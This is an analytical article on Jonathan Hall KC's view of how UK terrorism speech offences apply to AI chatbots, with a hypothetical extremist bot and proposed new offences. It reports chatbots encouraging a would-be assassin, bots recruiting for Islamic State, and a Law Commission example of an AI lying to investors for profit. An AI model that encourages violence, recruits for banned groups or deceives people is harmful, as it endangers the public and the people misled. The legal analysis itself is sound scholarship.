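# Jonathan Hall KC on AI chatbots and the limits of UK terrorism law

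## The speech offences and Hall's chatbot test, 2006 to 2024

Jonathan Hall KC is a British barrister who served as the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation from May 2019 to November 2026. From January 2024 he argued that UK laws against terrorist speech have a gap. The offences require a person responsible for the words, but a chatbot (a program that holds conversations in ordinary language) can produce the same words without anyone a court could easily convict. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025) sets out his considered view, which is narrower than the headlines about it. People who publish AI-made propaganda or use AI to plan an attack already break the law, and the gap he saw is in content that a chatbot generates autonomously.

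The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a lawyer who reports to ministers and Parliament on how terrorism law works in practice. Annual reviews began in 1984 to better inform Parliament's yearly debates on renewing emergency powers, according to the history on the reviewer's website. The reviewer sees secret intelligence and ministerial correspondence but is not a judge, and cannot change the law or make ministers accept a recommendation. When Hall's report on the year 2024 reached Parliament in April 2026, the Home Office promised in a ministerial statement of a few lines, *Report of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2026), to consider his recommendations and respond in due course. Hall wrote eight annual reports, and from February 2024 he also held a post reviewing the law on threats from foreign states.

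### What the statutes punish

The main speech offence is encouragement of terrorism, in section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*. Parliament created it to meet a treaty duty. According to the Act's official notes, a Council of Europe convention requires its members to have an offence of "public provocation to commit a terrorist offence". Section 1 added to older English law, which already punished incitement.

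A prosecutor must first show that someone published a statement. A reasonable person must be likely to understand it as a "direct or indirect encouragement or other inducement" to commit, prepare or instigate terrorism. The encouragement must be aimed at some or all of the members of the public who receive the statement, so a private remark to one friend is not covered by the offence. Courts judge the meaning from the whole statement and from the circumstances and manner of its publication. The prosecutor does not have to show that the statement encouraged anybody.

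Indirect encouragement includes glorification, which means praise for terrorist acts, whether past, future or in general. Such praise counts only if the audience could reasonably be expected to infer that they should copy the conduct "in existing circumstances". Praise for a bombing last month, posted to a channel full of sympathisers, could well meet this condition, but praise for an assassination two centuries ago normally would not.

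To commit the offence, a person who publishes the statement, or causes another to publish it, must at that time either intend members of the public to be encouraged by it or be reckless about whether they will be. Recklessness means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. Summaries that describe encouragement of terrorism as a crime of "intent" are therefore wrong, and the error matters a good deal for chatbots. Somebody who posts a eulogy for a suicide bomber purely to get attention, knowing that a few followers may read it as a call to act, can be guilty without wanting an attack.

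If the prosecution cannot prove that a defendant intended encouragement, he has a defence if he shows that the statement neither expressed his views nor had his endorsement, and that this was clear when it was published. Police can serve a notice requiring a person to remove or alter online material. If he fails to comply within two working days without a reasonable excuse, the law treats him as having endorsed it. The maximum sentence is 15 years' imprisonment, which Parliament set in 2019.

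Section 2, dissemination of terrorist publications, covers anyone who distributes, sells, lends or electronically transmits a terrorist publication, keeps one in order to do so, or provides a service that enables others to read, hear or see one. A "publication" is an article or record of any description containing matter to read, listen to or watch. Its content may encourage terrorism, in much the same sense as in section 1, or be useful to someone preparing an attack, if the recipients would understand that to be wholly or mainly its purpose. The audience is anyone to whom the publication "is or may become available", and the section does not mention the public. Intent or recklessness is again sufficient, and the maximum sentence is again 15 years.

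Three more offences, all in the *Terrorism Act 2000*, concern proscribed organisations, which are groups the Home Secretary has banned under that Act. Section 12(1) makes it an offence to invite support other than money or property for such a group, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. Section 12(1A), which the *Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019* added, carries the same maximum and applies to anyone who "expresses an opinion or belief that is supportive of a proscribed organisation" while reckless about encouraging their audience to support it. Section 13 makes it an offence to wear, carry or display an article in public, or to publish an image of one, in a way that arouses reasonable suspicion of membership or support. The maximum sentence is six months, and the section's wording does not require intent or recklessness.

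These five provisions, the documentary offences for short, punish statements, publications and displays. Each begins with "a person" who does something, and four also depend on that person's purpose or awareness, or on somebody extending an invitation. This causes little trouble for a pamphlet, a video or a post, since whoever publishes it can read or watch it first.

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. The model calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, then usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. Those probabilities depend on everything already in the conversation, including the user's latest message. A chatbot's builder can steer its tone and opinions, but nobody can predict exactly what it will say to a stranger. This uncertainty does not automatically excuse the builder, because a person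 can be aware of a risk without knowing the precise words, but it makes awareness harder to prove.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and "Sarai"

The first British case in which court reporting linked chatbots with political violence involved none of these offences. On Christmas Day 2021 a police protection officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign under the Treason Act 1842, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. On 5 October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody and a further five on licence (*Sentencing Remarks*, 2023). Chail was to stay in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, until he was well enough for prison.

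Chail had joined Replika, an app on which users design an artificial companion, three weeks before the break-in and created a companion called Sarai. According to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, the two exchanged more than 5,000 messages. When Chail asked whether Sarai still loved him knowing he was an assassin, it replied, "Absolutely I do." When he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the bot called this "very wise" and, after he asked why, told him he was "very well trained". On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.

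A psychiatrist for the prosecution thought this supportive programming might have bolstered Chail's intentions. Another, who was treating him, thought his loneliness and depression had left him particularly vulnerable to it. But the case is weaker evidence of chatbot radicalisation than later accounts suggested. Hilliard found that Chail had conceived of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic, and Chail ordered the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he opened the app. Sarai's messages had expressed approval of the assassination, but those of 11 December included the statement that his purpose was to live. The judge accepted that Chail abandoned the plan inside the castle grounds because he remembered that statement.

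Chail was a person with a weapon, so existing law was enough to convict him. Sarai's messages were used in the case as evidence of his state of mind. If a human friend had written them, police could have asked what that friend knew and meant, and possibly brought charges, but with Replika there was no such person to interview. DIGIT, a technology news outlet, later reported that Hall used the case as an example in his annual report.

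### The test on Character.AI

Hall's interest in chatbots predated the sentencing. In June 2023, The National's *AI poses security threat, says UK counter terrorism advisor* (2023) reported his fear that extremists would use them to manipulate young people, and his plea to developers to give up their "tech utopian" outlook. Around the new year, he posed as an ordinary member of the public to try out bots on Character.AI, a website where people chat with bots that other users have created. He described the results in the Daily Telegraph on 1 January 2024 under the headline "Al-Adna did not stint in his glorification of Islamic State".

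The BBC's *Urgent need for terrorism AI laws, warns think tank* reports that Hall talked to several chatbots that seemed designed to imitate militant and extremist groups. One of them, Abu Mohammad al-Adna, tried to recruit him and professed "total dedication and devotion" to Islamic State, a proscribed organisation. Its creator had described it as a senior commander of the group. Hall also built an "Osama Bin Laden" bot with an "unbounded enthusiasm" for terrorism, which he quickly deleted. He did not assume that people who make such bots are terrorists, and thought their motives probably included shock value and experimentation, and possibly satire.

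In the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*, Hall explains that none of this was a crime because "only human beings can commit terrorism offences" and it was "hard to identify a person" whom the law could hold responsible for what the chatbot had generated. The first claim goes slightly too far. The 2006 Act sets out how police serve a takedown notice on a company, so Parliament clearly had corporate publishers in mind as well as individuals. His point about responsibility is stronger. Whoever created al-Adna wrote a description of the character but not the recruiting messages, Character.AI supplied the software but did not choose the character, and the chatbot replied only because Hall was typing to it. Some of the coverage made it sound impossible to identify a person responsible, but Hall's claim was more careful.

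Hall wanted legislation "capable of deterring the most cynical or reckless online conduct". According to the BBC, this meant holding both the creators of chatbots and the websites that host them responsible. He also complained that the Online Safety Act, passed the year before, did not suit generative AI.

Hall's test was an informal trial by one person on one website, written up as a newspaper article. It showed that the public could use at least one recruiting persona and that a lawyer with no special tools could make another. The trial was too limited to show how common such bots were, how they behaved across many conversations, or whether talking to one has ever led anyone towards violence.

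Character.AI did not dispute what Hall had seen. The company told the BBC that the episode was unfortunate and did not reflect the platform it was trying to build. It said that its terms of service forbid hate speech and extremism, that it trains its models to favour safe responses, and that it acts promptly when users flag content that breaks the rules. Flagging is a doubtful safeguard here, because a user who finds the bot persuasive has little reason to report it.

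The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, agreed with Hall on the law but was less alarmed about the scale of the threat. It saw a "clear need for legislation to keep up" and noted that the Online Safety Act was written mainly with social media in mind. It said ministers should "urgently consider" AI-specific legislation if AI companies could not show that they had invested enough in making their products safe, a condition the BBC's headline omitted. ISD's monitoring had found that extremist organisations made "relatively limited" use of generative AI.

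Gareth Mott, a research fellow in the cyber team at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, discussed Hall's trial in an interview for The Naked Scientists' *AI chatbots found to endorse terrorism*. He said Hall had played with some of the chatbots then available, which use the same kind of language model as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The Home Office said it was alert to the risks and would do all it could. Labour, then in opposition, had already promised to make it an offence to train AI to incite violence or radicalise vulnerable people.

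Later research supports ISD's caution about scale. Graphika's *Character Flaws*, a survey of platforms that host user-made characters, found no platform with more than 50 hateful or violent extremist personas among tens or even hundreds of thousands of bots, which is well under one per cent. This low count is somewhat reassuring about what a casual user will come across, but much less so about a user who wants such a companion, because that user can create one, as Hall did. Allen (2025), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, an essay that questions the evidence for the "terrorist chatbot", calls Hall's experiment "crude but telling", which seems fair. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) attempted to measure the risk more systematically, setting out a method for assessing both general-purpose and companion chatbots for antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate.

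### The speech of October 2024

Hall returned to chatbots in a London speech on 22 October 2024, *Generative AI, Drones, and Terrorism* (2024), which listed seven kinds of terrorist harm that might come from generative AI. Two concern propaganda, which AI can make cheaper to produce and translate, or more inventive through deepfakes. Two concern attacks, where AI might help with reconnaissance and weapons design or enable new methods such as cyber attacks. He also listed the overwhelming of content moderators and general damage to public life from disinformation. Chatbot radicalisation, the remaining harm, concerned him most because laws against terrorist speech "are designed with human speakers in mind".

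Hall was franker than in January, telling his audience that he was working on an "as yet unproven assumption" that particular words and images cause terrorist harm in the real world. He thought some cases supported it, notably the attacks explicitly inspired by footage of the Christchurch mosque shootings, but he acknowledged that others think this overstates the power of online content. He also suggested that generative AI might do some accidental good if the spread of deepfakes led people to doubt genuine execution videos.

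Most of the speech compared two older technologies, cars and the internet, to consider which one generative AI would resemble. Terrorists use cars to kill, as on Westminster Bridge in 2017, but there is no panic about cars because regulation covers manufacturers, drivers and vehicles. The internet grew up with few effective rules, and Hall blamed that period for much of the present alarm about it. He thought the answer for generative AI varied along what he called its lifecycle, the chain from the companies training large models to the person at the keyboard. At the top are a few rich firms that accept the need for product safety, much as car makers do. Further down, app makers can loosen the safeguards and users can get round them, and control becomes about as difficult as it is online.

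Hall used his own experiment as an example. Making the Bin Laden bot had been very easy, and he suspected that no amount of regulation further up the chain could have stopped him. This complicates his January call for hosting websites to answer for such bots alongside their creators. If rules for large companies cannot prevent such a bot, more of the responsibility has to fall on the person who makes it. Hall did not yet describe an offence aimed at that person. He called a ban or a freeze on the technology "unthinkable", asked for terrorism and hate laws to be kept up to date, and urged lawmakers to be ready to legislate quickly, "for example against harmful precursor behaviour".

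## The July 2025 report: which conduct the offences reach and which they miss

Hall set out his full legal analysis on 15 July 2025, in an annex on generative AI to *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, his annual report as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. He went through the terrorism offences one by one, asking who could be convicted when a machine produces the words. He was still referring readers to the annex in March 2026, in *Online Safety Act 2.0*, a note on internet regulation.

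Hall described generative AI as a "wicked child", capable of harm but without legal responsibility. Children under ten cannot be prosecuted in English law. Holding an adult responsible means looking into the child's upbringing, which for a chatbot means finding out who trained it, on what material, and who has been talking to it. This inquiry may well fail, because many people contribute to a model and none of them can be certain what it will generate next.

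Hall thought that companies that supply computing power or make general-purpose models were, like knife manufacturers, too remote from any eventual attack to deserve prosecution. He saw a more plausible defendant in someone who assembles a dataset to make a model favour terrorism, or who trains a chatbot for that purpose.

The annex covers the same seven harms as his 2024 speech, now labelled propaganda productivity, propaganda innovation, chatbot radicalisation, attack facilitation, attack innovation, moderation evasion and social degradation. Chatbot radicalisation was legally the hardest. Hall separated "end-user conduct", what the last person to interact with an AI tool does, from "upstream conduct", what anyone earlier in the chain does.

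To illustrate Hall's results, suppose a programmer takes a freely available language model and trains it further on the magazines and speeches of a proscribed neo-Nazi group. He gives the model the persona of the group's recruiter, calls it Warden and puts it online.

### The people who talk to Warden

One user asks Warden for a poster urging attacks on mosques and posts it on a public channel. Section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* clearly applies to him as if he had drawn the poster himself, because he saw it before publishing it. The same is true if Warden produced the poster unasked and he adopted it. Someone who uses AI to translate an al-Qaeda magazine, meaning to circulate it, commits the section 2 offence. If he also uses AI to alter the file so that automatic filters miss it, he gives the prosecution good evidence of intent or recklessness. But a good deal of terrorist propaganda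 is outside these offences, whoever makes it. Hall points out that pictures of atrocities and a group's branded material are often lawful, because the statutes punish encouragement of terrorist acts and support for banned groups, but not sympathy for terrorist aims.

A second user talks to Warden alone and shows nobody the conversation. Hall calls this a closed loop, or scenario A, and concludes that no documentary offence is possible, however incendiary the prompts. Encouraging a chatbot is not a crime, and no other person receives anything. Terrorism law leaves such a conversation "entirely unrestricted" unless the user begins to prepare an attack or acquires instructional material.

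This seems right, but a human recruiter who talks to one recruit in private does not commit the section 1 offence either. However, inviting support for a banned group is a crime even without publication, and if the recruit goes on to kill someone, the recruiter may be guilty as an accessory. This takes little encouragement. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper on AI agents that hire people to carry out crimes, cites the Court of Appeal's view in *R v Giannetto* that a man who hears of a plan to kill his wife and replies "oh goody" has said enough. Krook thinks a human in the place of Jaswant Singh Chail's chatbot companion would probably have been guilty on this basis. A chatbot cannot be an accessory, because it has neither legal personality nor a guilty mind.

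In Hall's scenario B the bot posts where many people can read it. A member of an open Telegram channel might, for example, ask Warden about the group's enemies, and Warden might reply to the whole channel that they should be killed. Hall accepts that this might count as reaching the public, depending on the number of users. But he thinks it "impossible" to show that the prompter published a statement whose likely consequences he understood, unless the prosecution can prove that he was able to predict the output. The offences of inviting or expressing support raise "formidable" evidential problems for the same reason. Section 13 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* is more promising because its test is reasonable suspicion. Hall's example is a user who tells a bot that he loves Hamas and asks for its flag to show his online friends.

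"Impossible" is too strong, because the *Terrorism Act 2006* accepts recklessness as well as intent, and recklessness concerns a risk. A stranger who puts one idle question to Warden may have no idea what it will say, but a regular user who has watched it call for murder all evening and then prompts it again knows the risk, even if he cannot predict the wording. The prompter may also be a publisher. The Act's definition of publishing includes using someone else's electronic service "so as to enable or to facilitate access by the public to the statement", which fairly describes what the regular user has done.

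### The builder

Hall thought that none of the documentary offences could be used against the programmer himself if he wanted Warden to spread the group's message but had no attack in mind.

On Hall's reading, he does not commit the section 1 offence because he is not the "publisher" of what Warden later generates. Hall relies on a 2009 defamation case, *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica*, in which the High Court held that Google did not publish the snippets of text its search engine displayed automatically. Hall notes that defamation by platforms is a specialised area of law. A greater difficulty is that the *Terrorism Act 2006* has its own definition of publishing. Section 20 treats anyone who runs an electronic service through which the public can reach a statement as publishing it, and according to the Act's official notes this includes internet service providers. If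 the definition covers a company that only carries other people's words, it is hard to see why it would not cover a man who runs Warden in a public channel.

Hall's reading is more convincing for a programmer who trains the model but lets someone else host it, since he provides no service to the public. The same is true of a closed loop, where each reply goes to one user and the public arguably never has access to it. Even if the definition is wide, prosecutors may not use it. In *Explanation of offence* (2026), a short guide to section 1, Hall wrote that Parliament's takedown notices were drafted with "the unlikely possibility of prosecuting internet service providers" in mind. The police have never served one of these notices.

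Section 2 covers services that give access to terrorist publications, but Hall takes this to mean publications that already exist, whereas a chatbot composes something new. The Act gives his reading some support, because a court must decide whether something is a terrorist publication "as at the time of that conduct", and Warden's words do not yet exist when the programmer releases it.

The Act's definitions may create an exception. An "article" includes anything for storing data, and its contents include whatever "may be reproduced from it" with suitable equipment. Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training text. If Warden can reproduce the group's magazine, the file containing the model arguably contains the magazine too, and giving someone the file would be ordinary dissemination. This argument would not cover new text that Warden generates, which is what worried Hall.

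The section 5 offence of preparing acts of terrorism covers any conduct, but only if its goal is an act of terrorism. Hall argues that encouragement is not such an act, because the statutory definition of terrorism requires something like serious violence, serious damage to property or a serious risk to public health. An offence of encouraging "acts of terrorism" would also be circular if encouragement were one of those acts. A programmer who prepares only to spread propaganda therefore does not commit the section 5 offence, even if he does so to benefit a banned group.

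### Encouraging, assisting and failing to prevent

This leaves inchoate liability, which is criminal liability before or without a completed offence. If Warden's builder and the people who post its output are working together as a propaganda cell, they are all guilty of conspiracy. Usually the prosecution will have no such agreement to rely on, so Hall looked at the little-used *Serious Crime Act 2007*. Section 44 applies to a person who does something capable of encouraging or assisting an offence and intends to encourage or assist it. Section 45 applies if he merely believes that the offence will be committed and that his act will encourage or assist it. Under either section, he can be guilty even if nobody commits the offence.

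Section 44 can rarely be used against a chatbot's builder. In a closed loop the user commits no speech offence, so the builder has not assisted one. In the open channel the difficulty is the builder's distance from the offence, because the Act mainly concerns direct encouragement or assistance. A person further back is responsible for someone else's encouragement or assistance only if he "arranges for" that person to provide it, and a programmer has not done this if a stranger later decides to host his model. The programmer must also intend the narrow kind of content that the documentary offences prohibit, not just propaganda in general. Foreseeing that his work will help does not by itself amount to intent under section 44.

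Section 45 avoids the problem of intention, but Parliament restricted it. Schedule 3 to the Act lists offences that courts must disregard when applying section 45, including encouragement and dissemination under the Terrorism Act 2006. These two were added late. In the 2007 committee debate on TheyWorkForYou's *Schedule 3* page, the government's spokesman presents them as part of a batch of extra offences it has "discovered", and hopes that the list is now complete. Hall explains the exclusion as a guard against overcriminalisation, since these offences already cover conduct some way removed from any violence. But Parliament did not exclude the offences of supporting a banned group, which Hall calls inconsistent. A person who supplies Warden believing that users will write posts in support of the group may therefore be guilty under section 45, while one who believes that they will use it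 to urge bombings is not.

Hall's account of the 2007 Act is still somewhat too pessimistic. Where the main offence requires a guilty mind, section 47 lets the prosecution rely on the helper's own state of mind instead of the other person's. If the builder knows and intends what Warden will post, the ignorance of a prompter in the open channel is therefore less of an obstacle to prosecuting the builder. Hall also writes that the creator of a chatbot designed to radicalise lone individuals would do nothing capable of encouraging a terrorism offence. This is true of the speech offences, but a creator who wants his users to kill people is encouraging murder, and section 44 seems to apply to him in the ordinary way.

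Hall also considered whether a developer could be guilty for doing nothing. Under the 2007 Act an "act" includes a failure to take reasonable steps to discharge a duty, so liability depends on whether developers have such a duty. The best candidate is the duty in *R v Miller* to counteract a danger one has created. In that case the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a squatter who fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. A programmer who learns that extremists are using his chatbot might seem to be in the same position.

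Hall thought this "highly doubtful". He knew of no precedent for such a duty where the danger comes from helping people to produce speech, and he compared the developer to someone who sells a word processor. Newspapers have no general duty to censor themselves in case a reader reacts violently. The word processor is a poor comparison for Warden, because Warden composes the sentences itself and its builder chose to train it on neo-Nazi magazines. The newspaper comparison is stronger. Miller's mattress would burn whatever anyone else decided, whereas words lead to an attack only if another person chooses to carry one out. Hall added that the Online Safety Act places duties on providers of online services, not on programmers as such.

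### Why attack planning is different

A third user asks Warden to help him plan an attack that he intends to carry out. He is alone with the bot, as in a closed loop, but he still commits an offence because section 5 applies to any conduct in preparation for terrorism, including consulting a chatbot. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. His laptop also becomes an article held for terrorist purposes under section 57 of the *Terrorism Act 2000*.

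Even without that intention he may commit an offence under section 58, which punishes possessing or collecting information that is by its nature of practical help to a terrorist. Hall thinks the offence could cover a model specially adapted to give such advice. He relies on a House of Lords ruling that an electronic key counts as useful information if it gives access to other useful information. But people generally use these models over the internet, which makes it hard to prove that they possess one.

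If the builder designs Warden to help people carry out attacks, he too commits the section 5 offence, and probably the offences of providing terrorist training. Hall found one minor gap in the law. A user who teaches himself terrorist methods with an ordinary chatbot does not commit the offence of receiving training, because no person trained him. Hall otherwise judged the law adequate. Offences of preparation depend on what a person intends and does, and a prosecutor can prove both without establishing who wrote Warden's words.

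| Person | What they do with Warden | Outcome on Hall's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| User who posts | Publishes a poster it made, urging attacks | Guilty, as with any other tool |
| Lone user | Has a radicalising conversation that nobody else sees | No documentary offence |
| Channel member | Prompts it in public, and it calls for killings | State of mind very hard to prove; section 13 possible |
| Builder seeking propaganda | Trains and releases it as a recruiter | Rarely if ever guilty |
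| Attack planner | Uses it to prepare an attack | Guilty under sections 5 and 57, and often 58 |
| Builder seeking attacks | Designs it to help attackers | Guilty under section 5 and other offences |

### Companies and recklessness

Hall's claim in 2024 that "only human beings" can commit terrorism offences is inconsistent with section 18 of the 2006 Act. Under that section, when a company commits one of the Act's main offences with the consent or connivance of a director or similar officer, both are guilty. According to the official notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006*, dissemination is the offence that prosecutors are most likely to charge a company with. So a firm that ran Warden could itself be prosecuted. The annex is worded more carefully than the article, referring to the need to find "a responsible human".

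That version holds up fairly well against the objection, because a company's guilt usually depends on a person's. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that a company generally commits a crime only if a court can attribute a human being's acts and state of mind to it. Traditionally, that person must represent the company's "directing mind and will". A bill then before Parliament would have extended this to senior managers for all offences. The prosecution would still have to find a manager who knew enough about Warden to be guilty.

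The Commission works through a comparable case from financial law that bears on how much that manager, or a lone programmer, must know. A company lets an AI system write to its investors, and the system starts to lie because lies bring in more money. No employee reads the messages. The Commission thinks recklessness may be difficult to prove, since the company did not know of any particular statement and may have considered lying highly unlikely. It also cites the legal scholar Mark Dsouza, who is less worried and thinks criminal law can already cope with AI, at least in the medium term.

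The example supports Hall's caution about ordinary developers, but it helps Warden's builder much less. The company got lies when it wanted honest letters, while Warden's builder used recruitment material to train a chatbot that would recruit people, and it did. He can hardly argue that the risk was remote or that taking it was reasonable.

Hall would probably answer that a chatbot's output depends overwhelmingly on what people ask it. He remarks that even an Osama bin Laden bot will provide a recipe for lemon sponge. He also worries about the maker of a general model, who may be virtually certain that somebody among millions of users will generate terrorist content. But recklessness already distinguishes that person from Warden's maker, because it requires the risk to be unreasonable. A general model has far more legitimate uses to weigh against the risk than Warden, which has very few.

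Timing is a harder problem for the prosecution. Section 1 requires intent or recklessness at the moment of publication, when the builder may be asleep. To convict him, a court would have to accept that what he already knew about how Warden behaves is enough. He must also count as a publisher, so recklessness is most useful against someone who keeps a bot running in public.

### Innocent agency

The old legal doctrine of innocent agency offers a reply to the "wicked child" comparison. If an adult sends a six-year-old into a shop to steal, the law treats the adult as the perpetrator and the child as an innocent agent, meaning someone who carries out a crime without being legally responsible for it. If Warden is like a child, the same reasoning might make its builder responsible for its words.

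Scholars disagree about the limits of this doctrine even where everyone is human. In *Common Sense, Innocent Agency, and Causation*, Alldridge (1992) disputed another writer's analysis of cases in which an innocent party unknowingly poisons someone. In Krook's scenarios the roles are reversed, so the AI gives the orders and the innocent agents are the people it hires, who may not know they are taking part in a crime.

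The doctrine may not be needed for Warden, because software is not an agent in the legal sense, and a man who programs a bot to post one fixed slogan every hour has plainly published the slogan himself. The remaining question is whether he also publishes words he cannot predict. The adult outside the shop knows what he wants the child to take, whereas Warden's builder knows only the kind of thing he wants it to write, although section 1 prohibits exactly that kind of thing. Hall would probably reply that most developers resemble a parent who has brought up a child badly, rather than one who has sent it out to steal. This is convincing for a general-purpose model, but less so for Warden, because its builder set it up to recruit.

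This argument also applies to the closed loop, because the offence of inviting support does not require publication. Hall accepts that training or supplying a model might lead to liability under section 12 if the prosecution could prove that a supportive statement "was in fact created". Warden's stored conversations could provide that proof. If a court treated Warden's invitations as its builder's own, the builder could be guilty over a conversation that only one user saw, although the user would have committed no offence by having it.

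## The July 2025 report: the new offence Hall proposed and the case against it

To convict Warden's builder under existing law, a prosecutor usually has to connect him with something that happens after the chatbot is built. Hall thought that if Parliament wanted a new offence, it should remove that requirement and make it a crime to make or supply the chatbot, whether or not anyone used it.

English law already has offences like this, which Hall calls tool-type offences. His model was section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which was added later to target the "hacker tools" of organised criminals. It covers anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a program, intending it to be used for hacking or a related offence. It also covers suppliers who believe such use is likely, and anyone who obtains a program in order to hack with it or pass it on. Lewys Martin, for example,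 committed this offence by having Jaindos, software capable of cyberattacks. The *Fraud Act 2006* treats tools for fraud similarly. A bill that Parliament did not pass before the 2024 general election would have extended the idea to templates for 3D-printed guns and to SIM farms, which are banks of phone cards that fraudsters use to send messages in bulk.

The main advantage is that the offence would apply earlier. A programmer whose finished hacking tool is still on his own laptop has arguably not yet encouraged or assisted anyone under the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, but section 3A already applies to him. A similar offence for AI would cover someone who builds a model that a stranger later decides to host, a case the 2007 Act tends not to cover.

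### Defining a terrorist chatbot

Copying section 3A would not be enough for chatbots, because it requires the maker to have a crime in mind, and a user who lets Warden radicalise him in a closed loop commits no crime by talking to it. Hall therefore considered changing what the maker must intend. A person would be guilty if he made, adapted, supplied, possessed or accessed any generative AI, intending it to generate a statement that encouraged terrorism or supported a proscribed organisation. This would avoid the need to define a terrorist chatbot, because the offence could involve any generative AI model.

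Hall rejected this version as too broad. It would catch someone experimenting with a chatbot for satire, because it depends only on the words the bot generates and not on their likely effect. It would probably have covered Hall's own bin Laden bot. It would also expose the makers of general models to liability. In English criminal law, a jury may find that a person intended a result he knew to be virtually certain, even if he did not want it, and some misuse of a popular model is virtually certain.

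The threat to general models looks easier to remove than Hall suggests, because a new offence could borrow the rule in section 44 of the 2007 Act that foresight alone is not intent. The threat to satire is harder to remove. Parliament could limit the offence to makers who intend real people to be encouraged, or are reckless about it, but the prosecution would then have to prove what a maker thought about users he had never met.

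Hall thought an offence based on the program's purpose would be more acceptable. The prosecution would have to show that the defendant knew the chatbot was specially designed to produce terrorism content, and intended or believed that people would use it that way. This would protect the makers of general models, but Hall foresaw "immense difficulties" of proof, because terrorism content is a narrow category. Warden's builder could say he only wanted a bot that sounded like a neo-Nazi, and the training data would not prove that he intended it to produce output that breaks terrorism law.

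### The hatred offence

Hall's preferred offence avoids the word terrorism. It would punish making a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on the grounds of race, religion or sexuality. Warden's training data would be much stronger evidence of such a design. Hall thought that hatred of Jews, Muslims, Black people and gay people "probably covers the bases for most terrorist propaganda". He suggested the same approach for software that helps such material get past platforms' filters. He did not think evading moderation was wrong in itself, since a platform might, for example, ban criticism of Russia.

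Hall formally recommended that the government "should consider legislating against the creation or possession of computer programmes" that are "designed to stir up racial or religious hatred". This wording omits sexuality and the word "specifically", both of which appear in his analysis. It also includes possession, which section 3A punishes only if the person obtained the tool for a criminal purpose. Some coverage made the recommendation sound firmer than it was. The Press Association reported, in the John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*, that Hall suggested new laws "should be brought in".

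The hatred offence may not avoid the problem of proof as easily as Hall hoped, because stirring up hatred is itself a narrowly defined crime. As the law firm Kingsley Napley explains, the racial offences in the *Public Order Act 1986* require words, behaviour or material that is threatening, abusive or insulting. The offences covering religion and sexual orientation are narrower. They require threatening words and an intention to stir up hatred, and the Act expressly protects ridicule and insult of religions. Suppose someone builds a bot that argues politely, with invented statistics, that one race is inferior. He may want readers to hate that race, but a person who published the same arguments might be committing no offence. Parliament would have to choose between banning a tool that produces lawful speech and requiring proof that the builder wanted it to produce unlawful speech. Requiring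 that proof would bring back a milder form of the difficulty that made Hall abandon the terrorism version.

The offence would also miss many cases. Hall expected most AI propaganda to come from standard tools, but a general-purpose model is not designed to stir up hatred, even if extremists often use it for that. Someone who removed such a model's safeguards would not commit the offence either, unless he did it to stir up hatred. Nor would the offence cover Jaswant Singh Chail's companion Sarai, which was designed as a virtual girlfriend. Even al-Adna, the bot that tried to recruit Hall, might fall outside it, because devotion to Islamic State is not the same as hatred of a racial or religious group. A bot that glorifies school shootings or urges the murder of politicians might fall outside it for the same reason. Hall's list does not include hatred of women.

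### Changing the Serious Crime Act

Hall also called the 2007 Act "seriously unwieldy" and proposed two changes. He wanted Parliament to replace the Act's rules on encouraging and assisting crime with simpler ones. He also wanted it to reconsider the exclusion of the encouragement and dissemination offences from section 45, which covers people who help with a crime they believe will happen but do not intend.

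These reforms would make prosecution easier only where the builder deals fairly directly with the people who use the model. They would also put ordinary AI companies at greater risk of prosecution, since these companies may well believe that some user will break the law. The Act has a defence of acting reasonably, but Hall thought a court might find it very hard to apply to a general model with many benefits and some criminal uses.

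Hall advised against two more obvious solutions. He argued that extending section 5 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* to people preparing to encourage terrorism would be absurd because the section covers any preparatory conduct, so a man could become a terrorist by sharpening a pencil to write a placard. He also advised against extending the section 1 offence to private communications to deal with closed loops, because this would have far-reaching effects on human conversation that he did not think were necessarily desirable.

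### The objections

Hall gave a long account of the case against legislating. He called it plausible that generative AI is just another technology that terrorists will exploit, like vans. One objection is remoteness, the principle that people should not be criminally liable for harm causally distant from what they did. Much hateful material circulates online, but little terrorism results. Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper at Finsbury Park in 2017, was obsessed with a BBC documentary about grooming gangs, but the BBC had no duty to anticipate his reaction.

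Hall's answer is to limit the offence to programs designed for a harmful purpose. This makes the builder more blameworthy but no closer to an attack. The comparison with hacking is also imperfect, since a hacking tool can damage a computer without persuading anyone, while Warden does harm only if a user adopts the views it promotes.

Hall worried that the possibility of a terrorism conviction could drive programmers out of the UK, and that Parliament might pass laws that soon became obsolete. His main answer to the risk to innovation was again to exclude general-purpose models from the offence, which should then affect few legitimate developers. He also listed alternatives to criminal law, including industry standards, outside audits, licensing and civil liability, but warned that internet companies do not have the same financial reasons as car makers to meet safety standards.

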